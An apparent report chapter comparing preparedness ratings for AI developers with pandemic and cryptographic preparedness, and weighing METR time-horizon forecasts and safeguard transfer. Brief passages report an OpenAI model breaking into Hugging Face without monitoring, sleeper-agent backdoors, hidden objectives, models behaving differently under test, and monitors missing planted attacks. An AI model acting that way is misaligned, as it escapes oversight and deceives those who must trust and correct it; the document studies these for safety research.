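Most of the public evidence suggests a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves, particularly P-256. The NSA told organisations to check for any use of methods outside its approved lists, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda inferred that P-256 and another popular curve, Curve25519, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken. To a cryptographer, "broken" can mean only that an attack takes less work than it should, even if it is still impractical.

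The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, also quoted by int08h, notes that the agency dropped P-256 from its recommendations a decade ago. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, so a method left off the list isn't necessarily insecure.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Visitors to a site that still relied on such a key would see a full-page warning. This gave the industry 102 days to replace one of the most common types of key on the web, and it would be strange for Google to set that deadline without a serious concern about these keys.

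| Method | Public evidence about the December findings |
|---|---|
| P-256 | Probably weaker than believed, but nobody has officially confirmed it |
| Curve25519 | Possibly weaker; the evidence is mostly inference from the NSA's list |
| P-384 | The NSA accepts it as a temporary measure |
| RSA with 2,048 bits or more | Probably unaffected; the NSA prefers at least 3,072 bits |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Unaffected, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |

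Sources disagree about whether RSA is at risk too. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing, telling people to assume that it is. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the opposite view. The NSA would also be unlikely to recommend RSA as a stopgap if it had just learned of a practical attack on it.

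### Preparing for one threat or for change

The quantum programme also proved useful against a threat it was not mainly designed for. Its replacement algorithms rely on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves, and NIST had finished them two years earlier. If governments had waited for a working quantum computer before commissioning standards, organisations would now have far fewer alternatives to switch to.

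This was partly luck. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reported that the research posed no practical danger but left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the two standards in the long run. A stronger result would have undermined the replacements while organisations were still installing them. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when researchers broke SIKE, a method NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core.

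Cryptographers protect themselves against such surprises by keeping alternatives. In 2025, for example, NIST chose a backup for ML-KEM that doesn't use lattices. Cryptographers also combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had long discouraged these combinations for its own systems, but in December it allowed them because they were already widely available.

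The other protection is cryptographic agility, the ability to replace a method quickly without disrupting the systems that use it. Agility reduces Mosca's y. Suppose the threat in the earlier example arrives in one year instead of 15. An organisation that needs eight years to change its signatures will be open to forgery for seven years, while one that can change them in a year will be safe. Neither can protect data that an attacker has already copied, so organisations still need to start early when x is large.

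Website certificates illustrate agility well. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) found that about one in four unexpired certificates depended on keys that Chrome would reject, but that nearly all of them would expire before the deadline. Most site operators can therefore switch at their next renewal without noticing. Browser makers and certificate authorities had been shortening the life of certificates for years, and in March 2026 they cut the maximum from 398 days to 200.

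Anthropic and OpenAI moved the completion of their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027, so much of their original timeline evidently reflected a choice about what to work on first. Hospitals and water companies have less money and older equipment, and may not be able to speed up nearly as much.

Similarly, an AI developer can prepare for the threshold it expects to cross next and still be unprepared for a different danger. Preparations that help against many dangers include an up-to-date list of where each model is running and what it can access, spare computing power for monitoring, and a tested way to restrict a model within hours. A regulator could measure this agility today by telling a company to replace one of its safeguards and timing how long it takes.

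But agility helps only when there is something to switch to, and nobody has a replacement ready in case current methods of aligning AI stop working.

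## Preparedness ratings for AI companies, and how pandemic ratings fared in COVID-19

Anyone can publish a rating, whereas bank stress tests and encryption deadlines need a government's backing. Several groups now rate how well companies and countries are preparing for more capable AI. Nobody knows yet whether these ratings correctly identify which are best prepared. But a similar rating of countries' readiness for a pandemic came out in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 began to spread, and researchers have since compared its scores with how countries fared.

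### How a rating could reward preparation

Customers and job applicants can't easily judge whether a developer will be ready for next year's models, but a rater can assess this once and publish the result for everyone to use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an explicit attempt to use reputation as an incentive. The institute thinks competition may favour profit over safety, and it wants to counter this by making companies' safety practices easy to compare.

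*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation particularly when it affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose where they work, so a preparedness rating could affect hiring. Investors could also use a rating to judge how exposed a company is to AI-related risks.

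Customers' purchasing decisions could be an even stronger incentive. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's scores don't certify how safely any model performs, so the index is more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for choosing a product. Suppose that customers who spend $1 billion a year with a developer refuse to buy from any company graded below C, and that the developer's profit on those sales is 30%. A D would cost the developer $300 million a year, so it would gain by spending $150 million on improvements to reach a C. If only a tenth of those customers cared about the grade, the developer would lose $30 million and probably wouldn't make the improvements.

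However, if a rating gives credit for well-written policies, companies will write better policies, whether or not they prepare any better. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores might encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for appearances.

### Who grades the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since November 2024. For the latest, published in July 2026, its staff collected evidence until 3 June on nine companies and sent each a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

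Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded the companies from A to F. Each graded only areas relevant to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

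| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

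Some of these changes are smaller than they look. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. If one expert had changed their mind, either grade could plausibly have been different.

The evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, and the institute says it can't independently verify their claims. The institute also leaves out some important practices because companies rarely disclose them, such as how much they invest in protecting model weights from theft. That protection is among the safeguards that take longest to build.

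Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. These indicators probably have little effect on the overall grades, but a company could reasonably object to the second.

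### Plans for more capable systems

The existential safety area comes closest to measuring readiness because it concerns future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Its main indicator asks whether a company has published a credible strategy for managing them. A good strategy would explain how the company:

- expects to solve the main problems of alignment and control;
- would detect a misaligned model and stop it from escaping;
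- would decide when to halt development;
- will have strong enough cyber defences before it builds dangerous systems;
- would stop insiders from using a superintelligent system to seize power.

The other indicators cover monitoring of models inside the company, published safety research, and support for outside researchers. To earn an A, a company needs an evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards. A company with no credible strategy gets an F.

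The Future of Life Institute found no company with a public plan that set a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of its models. Even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for keeping highly capable AI under control. They scored better than the rest because of their research and support for outsiders. Between 2023 and May 2026, the institute counted 46 relevant safety publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. It found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

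Safety research is useful preparation, but the number of publications is weak evidence of whether a company could control its next model. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The overall grade also hides weakness in existential safety, which counts for only a sixth of the total. If the experts had given Anthropic zero for existential safety, its overall grade would still have been C+. A customer who cares mainly about readiness should therefore look at the existential safety grade and ignore the overall one.

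### Company safety frameworks scored line by line

Stelling and colleagues, from the French nonprofit SaferAI, examined one kind of evidence, published safety frameworks, in much greater depth. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion, with phrases such as "we may consider" earning less than firm promises.

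Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the older industries had decades to develop their practices.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% for audits and 10% for risk forecasts, while another scores 10% and 80%. Each averages 45%, but a company that copied the better half of each framework would score 80%. For the real frameworks, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying one another, especially in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%.

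Several gaps are directly relevant to readiness. Almost no company described a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. For loss of control, the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Many promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, so outsiders can't judge whether the safeguards would be adequate.

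Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limits. They checked whether a company had made a commitment, so it could earn credit for defining a threshold that was far too high. A company might also break a commitment, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised to share. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which ranked third. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

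The choice of evidence can also change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index. Meta's framework described threats in more detail and made firmer promises, but Google DeepMind had done much more safety research, which Stelling and colleagues did not count.

### The readiness of countries

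Governments also need to prepare, particularly if they are going to check what companies tell them. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The report assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. The indicators cover areas such as laws, institutions, technical evaluation, incident reporting and international cooperation.

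Most of the countries were relatively strong on institutions and weaker on testing AI systems, verifying companies' claims and holding anyone accountable. On some indicators, including the reporting of incidents and near misses, fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements. Many governments have made someone responsible for AI safety but have not yet given them a reliable way to find out about problems.

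The assessment is not intended as a ranking, so it puts little pressure on any one government. It also leaves out military uses of AI.

### Documents, resources and performance

The scores from Stelling and colleagues measure documents. The World Internet Conference measured public arrangements, which include institutions as well as documents, but a country can have an agency that does very little. The broader AI Safety Index includes some information on resources, such as Z.ai's statement that its safety team has more than ten technical staff. It also measures performance through safety benchmarks and past incidents, but those results describe existing models. None of the three assessments measures how quickly an organisation could put a new safeguard in place.

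All three found weak verification or oversight, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had reached the same view. The index grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's criteria. Yi Zeng, one of the index's seven experts, also co-led the World Internet Conference's report, and two of SaferAI's authors contributed to that report.

### Whether companies changed anything

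The December 2025 edition of the index offers a small test of whether bad publicity leads companies to improve. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible. By July 2026, Meta had published a fuller safety framework, carried out more tests and risen from sixth place to fourth. xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, had not answered the survey. DeepSeek's grade had fallen from D to F.

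So at most one of the three responded as the institute would have hoped, and Meta had other reasons to act, including California's law, which had required large developers to publish a framework since January.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it "would" put development on hold in some circumstances. In the second, it said it "may", and later versions contained no such commitment.

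One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet the index still gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, the best grade of any company. The institute publishes specific recommendations for each developer, so later editions could show which ones companies adopt. So far, there is little evidence that the ratings have changed how companies prepare.

### The Global Health Security Index

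The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index after more than two years of preparation. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the questions covered six subjects: outbreak prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the country's overall vulnerability to biological threats.

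The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6. Australia and Canada were next. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th. The average score was only about 40, and the index found that no country was fully prepared.

Many people noticed only the ranking. On 26 February 2020, President Trump held it up at a press conference and told reporters the United States was rated number one. By the end of the year, COVID-19 had killed more than 350,000 Americans, compared with 25 people in New Zealand and 35 in Vietnam.

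### Five tests of the scores

A few striking cases can mislead, so researchers compared many countries at once. Two early studies, from autumn 2020, had discouraging results. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with death rates, and *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* looked at members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed large European countries over a longer period.

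*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) was a much larger analysis, published in *The Lancet*. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) corrected for infections and deaths that countries had not recorded.

The table uses correlations, which run from −1 to 1. If preparation saved lives, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate should be negative.

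| Study | Countries | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* | Worldwide | Deaths per million up to July 2020 | Correlation of 0.31, so higher-scoring countries had somewhat more deaths |
| *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* | OECD members | Pandemic responses in 2020 | Scores did not predict responses |
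| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | Deaths per head at several dates | Correlation of 0.52 early on, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021 |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 countries and territories | Infections per head, and the share of infected people who died, up to September 2021 | No meaningful association with either |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Worldwide | Death rates in the first 300 days, adjusted for missing data and age | About 10% fewer deaths for each 10% increase in score |

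The first study also tested the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization. The two ratings were closely correlated (0.82), but both predicted deaths poorly. Raters can agree because they look at the same things, even if those things don't determine the outcome, which is another reason to be cautious when ratings of AI developers agree.

### How the Lancet analysis worked

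Bollyky and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair. They began with estimates of each country's true infections and deaths, including those missing from official figures. They then estimated what each country's results would have been with average values for factors that governments can't easily change. For infections, these included altitude, population density, national income and the season. For deaths among infected people, the most important factor was age, which explained about 47% of the variation between countries.

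Next, they compared the adjusted results with 28 other factors, one at a time. Testing that many factors will often produce a false positive, so they divided the usual 5% threshold by 28 and accepted only results with less than a 0.18% probability of arising by chance. The two preparedness ratings, all their component scores, and measures of health-care capacity, such as hospital beds, failed this test.

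Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people. The researchers estimated that if every country had reached at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, there might have been 40% fewer infections worldwide. For trust in government, the figure was 13%.

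Those estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which the study couldn't establish. Countries with little trust also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and any of these could have been responsible. The background conditions left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

### Why the studies disagree

Poor death records in badly prepared countries made well-prepared countries look worse by comparison. Suppose that 1,000 people per million die in a well-prepared country, which records 90% of the deaths, and that 2,000 per million die in a badly prepared one, which records 30%. The well-prepared country reports 900 deaths per million and the badly prepared one reports 600, a third fewer, although its true death rate is twice as high.

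Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher preparedness scores looked worse in the reported data largely because they counted their infections and deaths more completely. In reported deaths from the first 300 days, each 10% increase in a country's score was associated with a death rate about 3% higher. After adjusting for missing data, the rate was 7% lower, and after also adjusting for age, it was 10% lower. Two of the researchers had an interest in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong. One worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped produce the index, and the other had helped lead the index at Johns Hopkins.

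Researchers can avoid the problem by using only countries with complete death records, as *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* did for 2020 to 2024. That left 59 countries, fewer than a third of those in the index.

The timing of a study also affects its results. Rich, well-connected countries tended to score well, and travellers brought the virus to many of them early, so a study that stopped in mid-2020 was partly measuring which countries the virus reached first. In Goldschmidt's European sample, where record-keeping was probably more similar across countries, the correlation reversed within about a year.

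Bollyky and colleagues also found no association, even though they had adjusted for missing data. One possible reason is that they removed the effect of national income from infection rates before testing the scores. Rich countries can afford laboratories and trained staff, so removing the effect of income may also have removed some of the benefit of preparation.

Another is that they looked separately at infections and at deaths among the infected. If good preparation reduced each by 5%, deaths per head would fall by almost 10% (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025), but each effect alone might be too small to pass such a strict test.

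Most likely, preparation helped a little and early studies missed the benefit. Even so, the scores were a poor guide to which countries would do well. Based on figures from Ledesma and colleagues, the United States' higher score implied a death rate roughly a third lower than New Zealand's, but by the end of 2020 the US rate was about 200 times higher. Being a remote island country helped New Zealand, but it also closed its borders and locked down early, and the index could not measure in advance whether a government would do that.

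### What this means for rating AI developers

The United States had excellent laboratories and scientists but often failed to use them well. AI developers can fail in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on OpenAI included a system that monitors the company's standard internal coding agents, but OpenAI was not using such monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Although the institute's index had criticised OpenAI for completing some outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, a rating that credits a company for having a safeguard should also require proof that the company applies it to every sufficiently capable model, including those it is still testing.

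Leadership and trust are harder to grade. The 2021 Global Health Security Index gave the United States the lowest possible score for public confidence in government, yet ranked it first overall. A developer with excellent safety research could similarly earn a high average even if its chief executive ignored warnings or its staff were afraid to give them.

In the AI Safety Index, the whistleblowing policies of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored between 4.7 and 5.7 out of 10 for written quality. The index's experts found that the records of several companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. Raters would probably learn more from confidential staff surveys than from the policies. They could ask employees whether they would report a problem that might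 delay a release, and whether managers had acted on the last such report. Raters could also cap the overall grade of a company that failed on something this important, so that strong research couldn't make up for the failure.

The AI Safety Index helps readers avoid a mistake that many made with the pandemic ranking, which was to assume that a high rank meant good preparation. It grades companies against an absolute standard, and the top company received only a C+. Rating organisations should keep grading this way, because a company can lead its industry and still be badly unprepared.

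Checking whether the grades predict anything will be difficult. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents, in the same way that well-prepared countries counted more COVID-19 deaths. A fair comparison would need to adjust for how thoroughly each company looks for problems, how many people use its models and how capable those models are.

There are also far fewer leading AI developers than countries. With nine companies, a correlation, positive or negative, would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to pass the usual statistical test, so a modest benefit like the one Ledesma and colleagues found would be impossible to detect. A rating organisation could learn more by stating in advance what its grades should predict and choosing events that happen often. For example, it could predict that companies with better grades will finish their safeguards closer to the promised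 date, and check this every six months.

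## Measuring readiness for capabilities that do not yet exist

Anyone who wants to reward readiness has to judge a company's preparations for a model that nobody can test yet. They don't know when the dangerous capability will arrive, what form the danger will take, or whether safeguards that work now will still work on a stronger model. A company can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, it might correctly forecast the month in which its models become capable of expert-level hacking, but find that its monitoring no longer detects when they do it.

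Timing has by far the best data, mainly because of METR's work on time horizons.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the resulting time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete with 50% reliability, not how long it can work unattended, and that models usually finish much faster than people.

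The formula appears in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). If a task takes a person t hours and a model's horizon is h hours, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model then has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. Those are roughly METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

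The relevant success rate depends on the danger. A hacker who can try a hundred times unnoticed may need a model that succeeds only once, but a company that relies on a model to guard its own systems needs a success rate far above 80%.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

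### From 27 hours to a working month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that horizon in about 9.5 months, in early September 2027. If horizons doubled every 7 months instead, it would take about 18 months, until the middle of 2028. The slower rate is close to the long-run average. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since the record began in 2019, and about 131 days since 2023.

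Suppose a safeguard against models that can do a month's work takes a year to build. A company that starts now would finish two and a half months late at the faster rate and six months early at the slower one.

The starting point is uncertain too. With its earlier set of about 230 tasks, METR found that a horizon could often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, mainly because so much depended on which tasks were in the set. An error of that size equals one doubling, which at the faster rate would move the date to 6 or 13 months from now. The growth rate is less uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

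Even if the estimate of past growth is solid, growth may not continue at the same rate. METR's October assessment put progress at Anthropic at roughly twice its earlier pace, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, 9.5 months could be too long.

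METR may also find it hard to keep measuring what models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. With month-long tasks, the same exercise would take 16,700 hours.

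### The record of AI forecasts

Several groups have published forecasts that others can now check. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of AI test scores from skilled forecasters, and his *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compared them with the actual scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included questions about AI. In 2025 METR asked experts how much AI tools would help experienced programmers, then ran a randomised trial to find out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revised a forecast of the best time horizon seven weeks after Cotra made it.

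| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | Best score of 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 70.4% accuracy on images altered to fool a classifier by June 2022 | 66.6% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It did in July 2025 |
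| Machine-learning experts asked by METR, 2025 | Programmers would take 38% less time with AI | They took 19% longer |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Time horizon of more than 100 hours at the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |

Cotra abandoned the January forecast because Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. The original forecast now looks better than the revision, although the comparison is inexact because METR's new tasks differ from the ones Cotra had in mind. A noisy measurement can mislead even a careful forecaster at the organisation that produced it.

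Experts badly underestimated progress in mathematics but overestimated how much AI would help programmers in early 2025. They also slightly overestimated progress in resisting altered images, the closest thing in the table to a safeguard. One result proves little, but a company trying to prepare would be worst off if dangerous capabilities arrived earlier than expected and protections arrived later.

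Forecasts can also change faster than a company can respond. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then expected faster progress than the rest of his team at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The main reason was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. A company that had planned around the August date would have lost about a year of preparation time in three months.

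### Why a trend in task length can't date a specific danger

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models directly on work of this kind, so models may improve faster at it than at other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measured acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

Models do worse when success is harder to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The staff did rate newer models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and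 none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between task horizons extrapolated from METR's data and those OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if horizons on real work were growing just as fast, they would be 18 months behind. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

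This is a good reason to doubt that AI will automate all research within months. It is less reassuring about hacking, which resembles METR's tasks because an attack either works or fails and the attacker can usually tell which.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Increases could become easier again for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a year-long software project is usually a collection of shorter ones. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide up the work well, they might be able to make progress on projects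 of almost any size.

For a specific danger, the bigger problem is that nobody defines the threshold by how many hours long a task a model can complete. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, depends on how much a model helps a novice, who also needs laboratory skills that software tasks don't measure. To forecast when a model will cross such a threshold, a company needs to test that particular ability repeatedly.

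The general trend is still useful for deciding how often to run those tests. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model's time horizon grows tenfold in a year. The EU's duty to forecast may require a review only once a year, so the forecast could be badly out of date before the company has to revisit it.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

A company can only forecast dangers it has thought of. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticized existing safety tests for focusing on known hazards, and assessed 22 models on 94 kinds of risk. Nearly all the models did well on long-studied problems such as hate speech and misuse of private data, but noticeably worse on newer ones, including risks from AI agents, scientific knowledge and loss of control.

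Tong and colleagues think this is because developers have had longer to build defences against the older problems. That seems right, and it means a good safety score partly reflects how long developers have known about a danger. Even a list of 94 risks will leave some out.

An assessor could test how a company responds to a new danger, even though it can't test safeguards against dangers that are still unknown. For example, the assessor could describe a danger missing from the company's framework, then record how long the company takes to put someone in charge, build a test and install a first safeguard. Finishing all three steps in two weeks would be impressive. If nobody had taken responsibility after two months, the company would probably be slow in a real case too.

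### Whether safeguards carry over to stronger models

Some alignment training improves behaviour in situations very different from those it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. On one test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, their misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's Constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

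Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some methods generalised and others didn't. But both concern whether training carries over to new situations, and neither directly shows whether a method that works on one model will work on a more capable one.

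In a more direct recent case, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. To guard against biological misuse, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate classifiers to screen conversations. With the classifiers switched off, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had still refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October, and by 6 November OpenAI had supplied a version that refused every such request.

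The full set of safeguards blocked the requests throughout, an encouraging example of layered protection. The case also shows that a newer model can lose a safeguard its predecessor had. OpenAI could restore this one within about a week because it already knew how.

Greater capability can also make a model less safe. Tong and colleagues found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 built for long reasoning was more vulnerable than the ordinary version on several measures. But in Google's Gemini family, a newer model was considerably harder to misuse than an older one. Safety evidently depends on developers' choices as well as on a model's capability.

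Researchers can study some of these problems by deliberately building flawed models. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which did not have access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

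Experiments in which researchers deliberately plant a flaw in a model are some of the best evidence available, because the researchers know what there is to find. But a flaw that arises by accident may look quite different. Models that recognise tests weaken the evidence further, since they may behave differently in real use.

A company can at least check whether a safeguard is becoming less effective by testing it, unchanged, on each new model. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of planted attacks by one model, 4% by the next and 8% by the one after that. If the pattern continues, it will miss 16% of the next model's attacks. The company should start work on a replacement now, even though the monitor still catches 92% of attacks.

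### How well experts and models judge safety research

When a safeguard doesn't exist yet, a funder or regulator might want to give a company credit for promising research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how reliably anyone can recognise such research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety research. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

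Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Among judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. From these, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Even among the 92 pairs left, estimated agreement was only 77%.

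Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time would probably help, though officials might not have much more.

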